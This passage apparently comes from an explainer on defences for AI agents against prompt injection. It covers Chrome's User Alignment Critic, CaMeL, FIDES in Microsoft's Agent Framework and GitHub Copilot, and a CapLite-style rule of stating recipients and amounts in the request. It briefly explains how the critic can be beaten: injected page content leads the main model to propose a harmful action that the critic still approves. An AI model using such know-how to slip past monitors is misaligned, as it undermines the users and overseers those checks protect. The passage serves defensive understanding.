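No widely used personal assistant appears to run CaMeL itself. The closest thing for most people is the User Alignment Critic, a second model in Google's Chrome browser. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that CaMeL and the dual-model proposal partly inspired it. The critic sees a description of each proposed action but not the web page, and rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. Google Cloud lists it among the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature.

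Chrome's critic does not provide CaMeL's guarantee, because the main model still uses the web pages it reads to plan. To succeed, an attack must make that model propose a harmful action that the critic approves. Chrome also sets firmer limits, such as restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task and asking the user before a purchase.

Programmers can try FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, or turn it on in GitHub Copilot's command-line program. Microsoft calls both versions experimental, and the Copilot version covers only some of the tools that work with GitHub.

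Owners of other agents can follow CapLite's rule by putting the recipient, amount and file name in the request, so the agent doesn't have to take them from something it reads. The agent's software will not enforce this, but the owner can then compare each action with the request before approving it.
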